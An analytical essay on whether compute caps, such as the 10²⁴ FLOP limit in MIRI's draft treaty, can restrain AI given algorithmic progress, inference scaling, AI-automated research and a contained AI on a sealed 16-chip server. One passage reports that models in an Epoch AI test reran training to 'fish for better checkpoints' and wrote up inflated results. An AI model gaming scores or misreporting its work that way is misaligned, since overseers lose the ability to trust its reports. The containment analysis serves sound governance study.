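The simplest approach is to fix a target and track how much compute developers need to reach it as methods improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that did this for image recognition. The training compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This rate is below both ranges.

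For language models, researchers have relied more on statistics. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fits a formula to 230 models, 103 of them transformers, that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error fell about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade, or by a factor of 2.8 each year.

Developers adopted better methods and bigger computers at the same time, so a statistical fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimate by a factor of about ten. Progress would then be about 2.2 times a year.

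Estimates also depend on what counts as capability. The 22,000-fold figure is based on how well models predict text, but Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have increasingly come from work done after initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before answering. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to models that reason at length was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though these models also use much more compute to run. An estimate over a short period that includes such a change will be far higher than a ten-year average.

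### Three years under a 10²⁴ FLOP cap

If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a training run at a cap of K can achieve what would have taken K × rᵗ at the start. The table applies this to the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column shows how low the cap would have to be after three years for the best permitted model to be no more capable than at the start.

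| Progress per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys after three years | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a permitted run would be equivalent to one using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. If it grows 60-fold a year, the run would be equivalent to one using about 200 times Aguirre's much looser cap. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could do the run in the last column in under four weeks at the 3-fold rate and in about five minutes at the 60-fold rate.

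These figures are not forecasts. The highest rate cannot last, because ten years of it would shrink a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to fewer than two million operations, barely enough for a network with a million weights to process one word. The comparison in the middle column also becomes meaningless at some point, because saying that a small run is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP assumes that somebody knows what a model trained with that much compute can do.

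A more basic problem is that the historical rates of algorithmic progress come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. A cap would stop that growth, so the historical rates apply only if they didn't depend on growing compute.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested how far progress in language models depended on large scale. They describe an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. If f is the same for every C, a small developer benefits as much as a large one.

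It need not be the same. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If α/β is 0.75, for example, the gain grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute. A small experiment might therefore greatly understate how much the new method would help in a large one.

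The researchers first reversed the improvements in a small modern transformer one at a time. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the improvements overlapped, the modern network measured only 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the leading design before transformers, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and networks that use only some of their weights at a time brought the total to about 76, around 290 times smaller than the 22,000 in the statistical estimate.

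They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, 29 times less to reach a harder one, and about 77 times less at the scale of 2017's models. The benefit of a second improvement, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text, also depended on scale.

All the improvements together come to 3,360-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. The two that depend on scale account for 88% of this in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress over the whole period might have been only 20-fold, or a factor of about 1.3 a year, which is slower than the improvement in hardware.

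The rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their weights at a time. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

This helps the case for caps, though less than it first appears to. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times the 2023 figure, so a permitted run could use transformers at a scale where they work extremely well. The cap would leave developers' existing gains intact but might slow further ones, because nobody who obeyed it could use methods that help only above the cap or run the experiments that reveal them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. If a cap cut the rate of progress from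 3 times a year to 1.5 times, three years of progress would weaken it by a factor of 3.4 instead of 27.

Nobody has measured how large that effect would be. The experiments used networks with at most 29 million weights, and the figure for 2023 is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude and is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. The team did no experiments on training data and did not cover methods introduced after 2023, some of which might work well at small scale.

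### Distillation and longer inference

A developer can also get more from a capped training run by using computation that the cap does not count. For example, it can distill a stronger "teacher" model trained before the cap. Lu (2025) explains in *On-Policy Distillation* that smaller models with stronger training often outperform larger, general models in the fields the smaller ones were trained for.

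However, distillation probably weakens a cap by only a limited amount, because somebody has to train the teacher model, and no better teachers would appear under an effective cap. Student models could approach the abilities of the best existing models, but would need some other source of improvement to go far beyond them.

Longer inference has no such teacher. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, sixty independent attempts will include at least one correct answer about 95% of the time. This helps only if something, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can recognise the correct answer. *Beyond Training* suggests, using illustrative figures rather than measurements, that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do what would otherwise take 10²⁶.

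Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities require a lot of inference, they may be practical only on large clusters that governments already monitor. But running one copy of a leading model takes only a few chips, compared with the 10,000 to 100,000 that training it may take. So a developer who needs only one good answer and can wait for it may not need a large cluster.

### Does AI research need experiments?

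A cap on training would also slow the search for better algorithms, because nobody can be sure that a training method works without training something. The cap would barely slow the search if better algorithms came from thought alone. Mathematics is close to that, since a computer can check a proof without an experiment, but research on neural networks is more like engineering.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

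software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

Here L is the research work done by people and AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. Ten times as much research work with the same compute gives about 3.5 times as much progress, and a hundred times as much work gives about 12.6 times as much. If a government cut a laboratory's experimental compute to a tenth, the laboratory would need 6.6 times as much research work to progress at the same rate.

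The form of the equation matters more than the exact exponents. In the equation, enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. But if a laboratory already had more good ideas than it could test, extra researchers would add nothing until it got more chips, unless they could design smaller experiments or spot which ideas would fail.

AI systems that do research also need compute to think, so a laboratory with fixed hardware has to divide it between running them and running their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, the best split is 55% for thinking and 45% for experiments, assuming the amount of thinking is proportional to the compute used for it.

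The best recent evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from Anthropic, which the evaluation organisation METR studied for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

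METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more chips, since their extra ideas would otherwise have to wait for compute. Under his equation, doubling research work alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling experimental compute as well makes it twice as fast. Once he allows for the extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, and he sees this as a reason to regulate experimental compute. But he infers the growth in chips partly from the company's incentives.

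AI labour and compute also rose together at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI said this coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and with more available compute. Neither company was working under a cap, so it is hard to tell from their experience how well AI labour could replace experiments if compute stopped growing.

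### What AI researchers can do with limited compute

The research group Epoch AI ran a test that comes closer to those conditions, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each, no internet access and the task of inventing a method for the later stages of training. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

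OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. A more generous count gives it 35%, but its technique made training much slower, and it seems to have copied older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by luck, which Fable 5 described in its notes as a way to "fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

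Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. They still failed to match the method fully, so lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Testing one method does not show how often AI would fail at others. But it does suggest that 3,000 GPU-hours was not the main obstacle, since even models that had probably seen the method fell short.

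Agents also struggled in other tests of whole research projects. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and then stuck with unpromising directions. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 research tasks. Each score is the share of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score that the agent closes, so an agent that raises a score from 11% to 74% closes 71% of the gap. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On tasks about initial training, which bear most directly on a training cap, no model averaged more than 6.2%. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so these figures are not a comparison with human researchers.

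AI does much better when people choose the problem. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

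These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. A research project consists of many tasks, and failure at a few of them can ruin it. If a project needed ten tasks in a row and an agent had a 79% chance of completing each, it would finish the project unaided about 9% of the time. With a person to catch the failures, the same agent could save weeks of work. For now, AI weakens a cap mainly by making human researchers faster, so restrictions on those researchers would still have some effect.

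The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts, using 18 models, to speed up the training of a very small language model. Some attempts lasted eight days on eight chips. Yet the company was not convinced that methods found this way would work in real training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' results give a reason for that doubt, since small experiments can miss the improvements that matter most at scale.

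### Lowering the cap

Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A government that loses track of chips can, with difficulty, find some of them again, but it cannot make researchers forget a training method, and copies of a published method soon spread widely. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

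Governments can respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, they would have to cut the cap by two-thirds annually, and it would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, the same reduction would take less than 14 months. With a cap of 10²² FLOP, the small clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could easily exceed the limit, and inspectors would struggle to find them.

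The falling limit would also restrict useful models. At the slower rate, it would drop below the compute used to train the materials model PET-OAM-XL after about two and a half years, and below that used for the German weather model AICON after just over five. Their developers would need exemptions, even though neither model is a step towards general AI.

The alternative is to slow the progress itself. Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Like the MIRI draft, he suggests regular interviews with researchers, and he adds that a secret programme might have trouble recruiting the most important ones unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states may not let inspectors into classified programmes. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less once AI could do the research alone.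 Barnett warns that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends acting before there is clear evidence that it has been reached.

Limiting experimental compute, as Tadepalli prefers, would avoid some of the difficulty of policing ideas, because chips are easier to count. The limit would work best against the large experiments that Gundlach and colleagues consider important, but smaller ones could escape it. Epoch AI's test, for example, used 3,000 GPU-hours, which is about eight days on a cluster of 16 chips.

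## What a compute cap bounds in a contained system

Sixteen H100 chips are the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Suppose that operators put an AI system on a server with exactly that many, disconnect it from every network, and give it only the data and tools they choose. People who expect the cap to limit such a system rely on an argument like this:

1. To achieve anything difficult, a system has to predict what its actions will lead to.
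2. Prediction takes computation.
3. The cap limits the system's computation.
4. The cap therefore limits what the system can achieve.

### Where the argument needs numbers

The claim that capability needs prediction is more plausible for a sealed server than for a free agent. A free agent can act, watch what happens and correct its mistakes, while a contained one must hand over a design and wait for someone to try it. But the predictions can be rough. GNoME's networks only had to pick crystals worth checking, and a car designer may only need to know which of two shapes has less drag. Mathematics hardly involves predicting the world, and the run in which Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm would probably have taken this server only a few hours.

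How much computation a prediction takes depends on the method. The amount has fallen greatly for fluids through better solvers, for weather through coarse-graining, and for proteins through stored measurements.

The cap also limits only the computation that happens on the server. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a weather emulator that took more than 80,000 hours of H100 time to train and makes a 15-day global forecast in one minute on one H100. If the operators install the trained network, the server can run these forecasts without any of the training computation counting toward the cap.

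The argument works only in a numerical form. A cap puts a task out of reach if

C_min(task, accuracy, stored knowledge) > B

B is the computation the cap allows. C_min is the least computation with which any method could do the task to the required accuracy, given what the system already has in its weights and data. B is easy to calculate, but C_min is usually unknown. A published method shows only that C_min is no higher than the compute that method uses. Showing that a task is out of reach requires a proof that every possible method needs more than B, and mathematicians have such proofs for very few natural problems.

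### A day's work on 16 chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² training operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their top speed. Each chip then performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so B is about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day, or 5 × 10²³ a year.

For running finished tools, chip time is a more reliable measure than operations, because developers usually publish how many seconds a job takes. Sixteen chips provide 384 hours of chip time a day. Turning that into a number of forecasts or structures requires several assumptions:

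- All 16 chips run all day on one kind of task and lose no time loading data or saving results.
- Each chip runs at the speed developers measured, and where they used a different chip, an H100 would take about as long.
- The inputs are ready. A weather emulator has the current state of the atmosphere, and a protein network has the related sequences, except where the time includes the search for them.
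- The server has enough ordinary processors, memory and storage to keep the chips busy.

The fastest weather emulator considered here, from *U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026), uses a coarse grid with points 1.5 degrees apart. It runs 60 steps of 12 hours, 30 days in total, in two seconds on an H100, so a 15-day forecast takes about one second. FourCastNet 3 uses a grid six times finer in each direction.

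NVIDIA gives timings for OpenFold2, an open version of AlphaFold 2, on protein chains of different lengths. In *AlphaFast*, Perry, Kim and Romero moved AlphaFold 3's sequence search onto GPUs, and each prediction, including the search, took eight seconds on four chips.

For materials and molecules, *UMA* reports that its current small potential calculates 24 steps per second for 1,000 atoms on one H100. *GenerativeQC* (2026) describes a program that ran 64 test calculations from a fresh start in 235 seconds on an H100. The calculations used DFT or Hartree–Fock, a related method, on groups of 3 to 96 atoms. Crystals can take much longer. In *Machine Learning Accelerated SSNEB for Efficient Minimum Energy Pathway Calculations* (2026), the widely used DFT program VASP took 191 seconds per structure for a solar-cell material on the newer B200 chip.

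| Task | Published time | Number per day on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 15-day global forecast, fine grid (FourCastNet 3) | 60 seconds | 23,000 |
| 15-day global forecast, coarse grid (U-Cast) | about 1 second | 1.4 million |
| Protein of 304 amino acids (OpenFold2) | 19 seconds | 71,000 |
| Protein of 914 amino acids (OpenFold2) | 82 seconds | 17,000 |
| AlphaFold 3 prediction with search (AlphaFast) | 8 seconds on four chips | 43,000 |
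| Learned-potential step for 1,000 atoms (UMA) | 1/24 second | 33 million |
| DFT or Hartree–Fock, 3 to 96 atoms (GenerativeQC) | 3.7 seconds on average | 376,000 |
| DFT on a small crystal (VASP) | 191 seconds | 7,200 |

These totals are upper limits for the software concerned, since real servers lose time between jobs, but even a tenth of each total would be large. A typical ensemble consists of 50 FourCastNet 3 forecasts, so the server could produce about 460 ensembles a day. A cap would have to leave the server less than 50 minutes of one chip's time per day to prevent it from producing even one. For comparison, Bonev and colleagues report that the European physics model takes about an hour per forecast on 96 ordinary processors, though on a finer grid.

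The server could also do a useful amount of DFT without an emulator. The speedup from adding one depends on how it is measured. On the B200, a learned potential took 0.28 seconds for the structure that took VASP 191 seconds, a factor of about 680. *FastCSP* (2025) reports an average factor of 22,000 for molecular crystals, but it divides CPU core-hours by GPU-hours. *The Python Simulations of Chemistry Framework* (2026) reports that one A100 can sometimes outperform 1,000 CPU cores at DFT, so the choice of units may account for much of the difference between the two factors.

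DFT also quickly becomes impractical as systems grow. In *Implementation of the multigrid Gaussian-Plane-Wave algorithm with GPU acceleration in PySCF* (2026), doubling a box of water from 256 molecules to 512 made each round of the calculation about seven times slower on an H100. That is close to the factor of eight expected when computation grows with the cube of the system's size. A cap therefore limits how large a system the server can study with DFT more than it limits how many small systems it can study.

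### Training compute and the legal thresholds

The same server could train many of these tools itself. Training U-Cast took 8.2 days on one H200, a chip that does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more memory. But training FourCastNet 3 took 1,024 H100s for 78 hours, then 512 A100s for 15 hours and finally 256 H100s for eight hours. OpenFold3-preview 2, an open network similar to AlphaFold 3, took 14 days to train on 256 H100s, according to *STORM* (2026).

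The table converts chip time to operations as if the chips ran at full speed, so the true figures are probably lower. The figure for UMA is its developers' rough estimate of their training budget.

| Emulator | What it predicts | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILMlip, largest model | Forces between atoms | 10²⁰ | 2 hours |
| U-Cast | Weather, coarse grid | 7 × 10²⁰ | 12 hours |
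| AICON | Weather, 13-kilometre grid | 3 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| UMA | Forces between atoms | about 10²² | 1 week |
| PET-OAM-XL | Forces between atoms | 7 × 10²² | 7 weeks |
| FourCastNet 3 | Weather, fine grid | 3 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| OpenFold3-preview 2 | Proteins and what they bind to | 3 × 10²³ | 7 months |

All of these are below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft would ban training. The largest are less than a thirtieth of the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, and less than a three-thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP cap that Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human*. The MIRI draft would also require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and limit them to methods on an official list. To stop someone from training U-Cast, a cap would have to be lower than what 16 chips can compute in half a day.

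Scher and colleagues say that general AI models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. Meta used a similar amount of compute to build one of the leading emulators of atomic forces. A threshold that is low for a general model can be high for a narrow one, because a narrow model has much less to learn. Most narrow tools are harmless, but a FLOP threshold is a poor way to find the few that might be harmful.

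Memory can be a tighter limit than total operations. One copy of FourCastNet 3 was too big to train on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so Bonev and colleagues split it across four chips in the first stage and 16 in the last. A server with eight chips could not have repeated the last stage in the same way, however long it ran.

### Three versions of the server

The sealed server's capabilities depend heavily on what its operators install. The table compares a server that has finished emulators, one that has only their training data, and one that has neither. The comparison assumes that the AI system can write its own scientific software in all three cases.

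| Server has | Weather | Proteins | Materials and molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished emulators | Thousands of forecasts on the first day | Tens of thousands of structures on the first day | Millions of steps on the first day |
| Data only | A coarse emulator after half a day of training, a fine one after 7 months | A network like OpenFold3-preview 2 after 7 months | A fast potential after 2 hours, a broad one after a week |
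| Neither | Simulated weather, but no forecasts of real weather | 68 years of simulation to match BioEmu's training data | Emulators for particular materials, probably within days |

A server with finished emulators can start at once, but it also has their faults. U-Cast becomes unstable after about 20 days, and its developers warn that it cannot be expected to work well in conditions unlike its training data, such as future climates. Running it more times would not correct these faults, so the operators would have to supply new data or a physics model.

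If a server holds only data, the training times in the table assume that the system already knows how to train the network. U-Cast's short training time depended on a particular recipe. Rühling Cachay and colleagues first trained the network to make single forecasts, then briefly trained it to make ensembles. Training it on ensembles from the start, with the same total compute, gave a result about 3% worse on the measure they tracked. Using a more common rule for adjusting the weights made some forecasts up to 15% worse.

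A system that had to rediscover such a recipe would need trial runs. The server could complete about 60 full U-Cast runs a month, enough to try many ideas. A single run the size of OpenFold3-preview 2 would take it seven months, so the system would have to rely on small experiments whose results might not hold at full size. The cap therefore slows the development of large tools much more than that of small ones.

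"Data only" can also include the results of a great deal of past computation, such as the physics modelling behind weather reanalyses. The 13 million structures behind OpenFold3-preview 2 include many that earlier networks predicted. If each H100 did the work of 1,000 processor cores, the server would need about seven years to redo each billion core-hours of the DFT calculations described in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*.

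A server with neither emulators nor data would have to start from known equations, and how far it got would vary by subject. It could do quite well in materials science. Users often adapt a general potential to one material with at most a few thousand DFT calculations, which the server could do in a day for a small crystal. Starting without a general potential would probably take more calculations, but would still be manageable.

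Proteins would be much harder. By the earlier rough estimate, the simulations behind BioEmu's training data took 9.6 million GPU-hours, which would take 16 chips about 68 years. The server would also have no measured structures to check its results against.

The system could write a physics model of the weather and use it to simulate a plausible atmosphere. If the model ran as fast as the European one, simulating 40 years of weather would take about 40 days on 96 ordinary processors. An emulator trained on the output would copy the physics model's errors, and it could not forecast next week's weather without measurements of today's.

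### How each barrier responds to a tighter cap

Suppose the operators cut the server's computation to a thousandth. The effect depends on which barrier the system faces.

| Barrier | Effect of a thousandfold cut | What limits the system more directly |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must run in order | None on a chain whose processor keeps its speed; a thousandth as many steps if every processor slows down | Speed of one chain and time available |
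| Search that grows as 2ⁿ | n falls by about ten | The search method |
| Chaos | The forecast reaches no less far ahead, but the system can make fewer forecasts | Precision of the measurements |
| Missing information | None | Data and experiments the operators supply |

Molecular dynamics is an example of work that must run in order. With UMA's small potential, one chip can advance a group of 1,000 atoms by about two million steps a day, or two nanoseconds at a femtosecond per step. At that rate, reaching one millisecond would take more than 1,300 years. The other 15 chips can run other simulations, but they cannot compute later steps of this one in advance. Sharing each step among several chips may help a little, though the chips lose time exchanging results. If the operators removed 15 chips, the system could run fewer simulations at once, but this one would run just as fast.

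The system can speed up a single chain only by using faster chips or taking fewer steps. BioEmu2 takes fewer steps by predicting the result of up to five billion at once, with some loss of reliability.

When a search grows as 2ⁿ, even a large cut in computation only slightly reduces the size of the problem a system can search exhaustively. If checking each combination takes 1,000 operations, the server can check every combination of about 60 yes-or-no choices in a day. It could manage about 50 with a thousandth of that computation, and only about 80 with a million times as much. A cap therefore takes away little, because brute force can do little on such problems even without one. If the system succeeds at a large search, it will have found a better method or accepted an approximate answer.

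Chaos limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, whether the forecast runs on the server or in the largest data centre. More computation allows more simulated forecasts, which give a better picture of what could happen. A storm with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about 23 times in 23,000 simulated forecasts, but probably not at all in 23. A tight cap could therefore cause the system to miss rare dangers without changing how many days ahead it can forecast ordinary weather.

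Missing information is part of what makes local wind hard to forecast. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compares FourCastNet 3 and another emulator with the European physics model. Their typical errors were almost the same, at 2.96, 2.94 and 2.89 metres per second, and all three badly underestimated strong winds. The errors differed more between stations than between short and long forecasts, perhaps because global grids miss the shape of nearby coasts and mountains. Running the same emulator more times would not supply those details, but a terrain map and local measurements might.

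### Broad models, copies and speed

A compute cap has the greatest effect where output grows in proportion to computation. A thousandfold cut shortens an exponential search by only about ten binary choices, but it removes 99.9% of the forecasts a system can make or the text it can write. Supporters of caps can therefore accept the whole argument about emulators and still have a strong case, because a cap firmly limits how much of this work a system can do.

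The cap most clearly limits the training of new general models. At full use, the server would take six years to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 and 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. By then, models trained elsewhere would be far more capable. Adapting an existing model is much easier. If fine-tuning takes 1% of the original compute, the server could do it for DeepSeek-V3 in about three weeks. A cap this tight therefore protects much better against new general models than against modified existing ones.

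The cap also limits how many copies of a system can work at once. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. The server's chips have a total of 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for one copy and some working space. One copy can handle several tasks at a time, but the tasks all share the same chips. If each token took 10¹³ operations, the server could produce about 140 million tokens a day. A data centre with 100,000 of the same chips could produce more than 6,000 times as many.

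The language model and the simulations share this hardware. The daily totals for weather, proteins and materials each assumed that the whole server worked on one task. If a terabyte of language-model weights occupies most of the memory, the system has to remove them before it can use all 16 chips for DFT. It cannot plan the next experiment while the DFT calculation runs, unless it keeps some chips for the language model or uses a smaller one.

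Slower work gives the operators more time to check each proposal and to stop if something looks wrong. But even this server runs the emulators too fast for people to keep up. No laboratory could test tens of thousands of protein structures a day. In such fields, the number of experiments the operators agree to run would limit progress more than the chips would.

### Today's running times and tomorrow's methods

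All the estimates for the sealed server depend on software that people happen to have now. Much of it is improving without any change of hardware:

- On grids of about one degree, an earlier weather emulator, AIFS-CRPS, needed 256 days of H100 time to train. Rühling Cachay and colleagues estimate 15 H200 days for theirs.
- Perry and colleagues made AlphaFold 3 predictions almost 23 times faster on one GPU, with no measurable loss of accuracy.
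- *AF_Cache* (2026) reports a similar improvement for pairs of proteins. The time per pair fell from 593 seconds to 69, mostly because the search for related sequences became much faster.
- UMA's small potential went from 16 steps per second to 24 on the same chip.
- In NVIDIA's *Performance in OpenFold3 NIM*, a software update removed seven to eight seconds from each prediction on an H100, which made short proteins about 3.5 times faster.

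A compute cap on a sealed server is less exposed to outside progress than a worldwide cap, because the operators can refuse to install better software. But the system may be able to improve its own software. Making code faster suits a contained system well because it requires no outside experiments. The system can time each version and check that the answers have not changed.

Improvements like these change the daily totals without creating new kinds of ability. A better method for training general models would matter more. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust if an approach other than deep learning succeeded, since it would probably need far less computation. Today's running times don't rule that out, because they are all upper limits on C_min. A cap can guarantee that a task is out of reach only if somebody knows a lower limit.

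Operators can allow for some progress in methods by setting the cap well below what known methods need. If a dangerous task takes 10²⁴ operations today, a cap of 10²¹ leaves a thousandfold margin. If methods became three times as efficient each year, that margin would last a little over six years, but a single new method could eliminate it at once. The cap would also stop the server from training AICON and would limit it to about 17 hours of computation in total.
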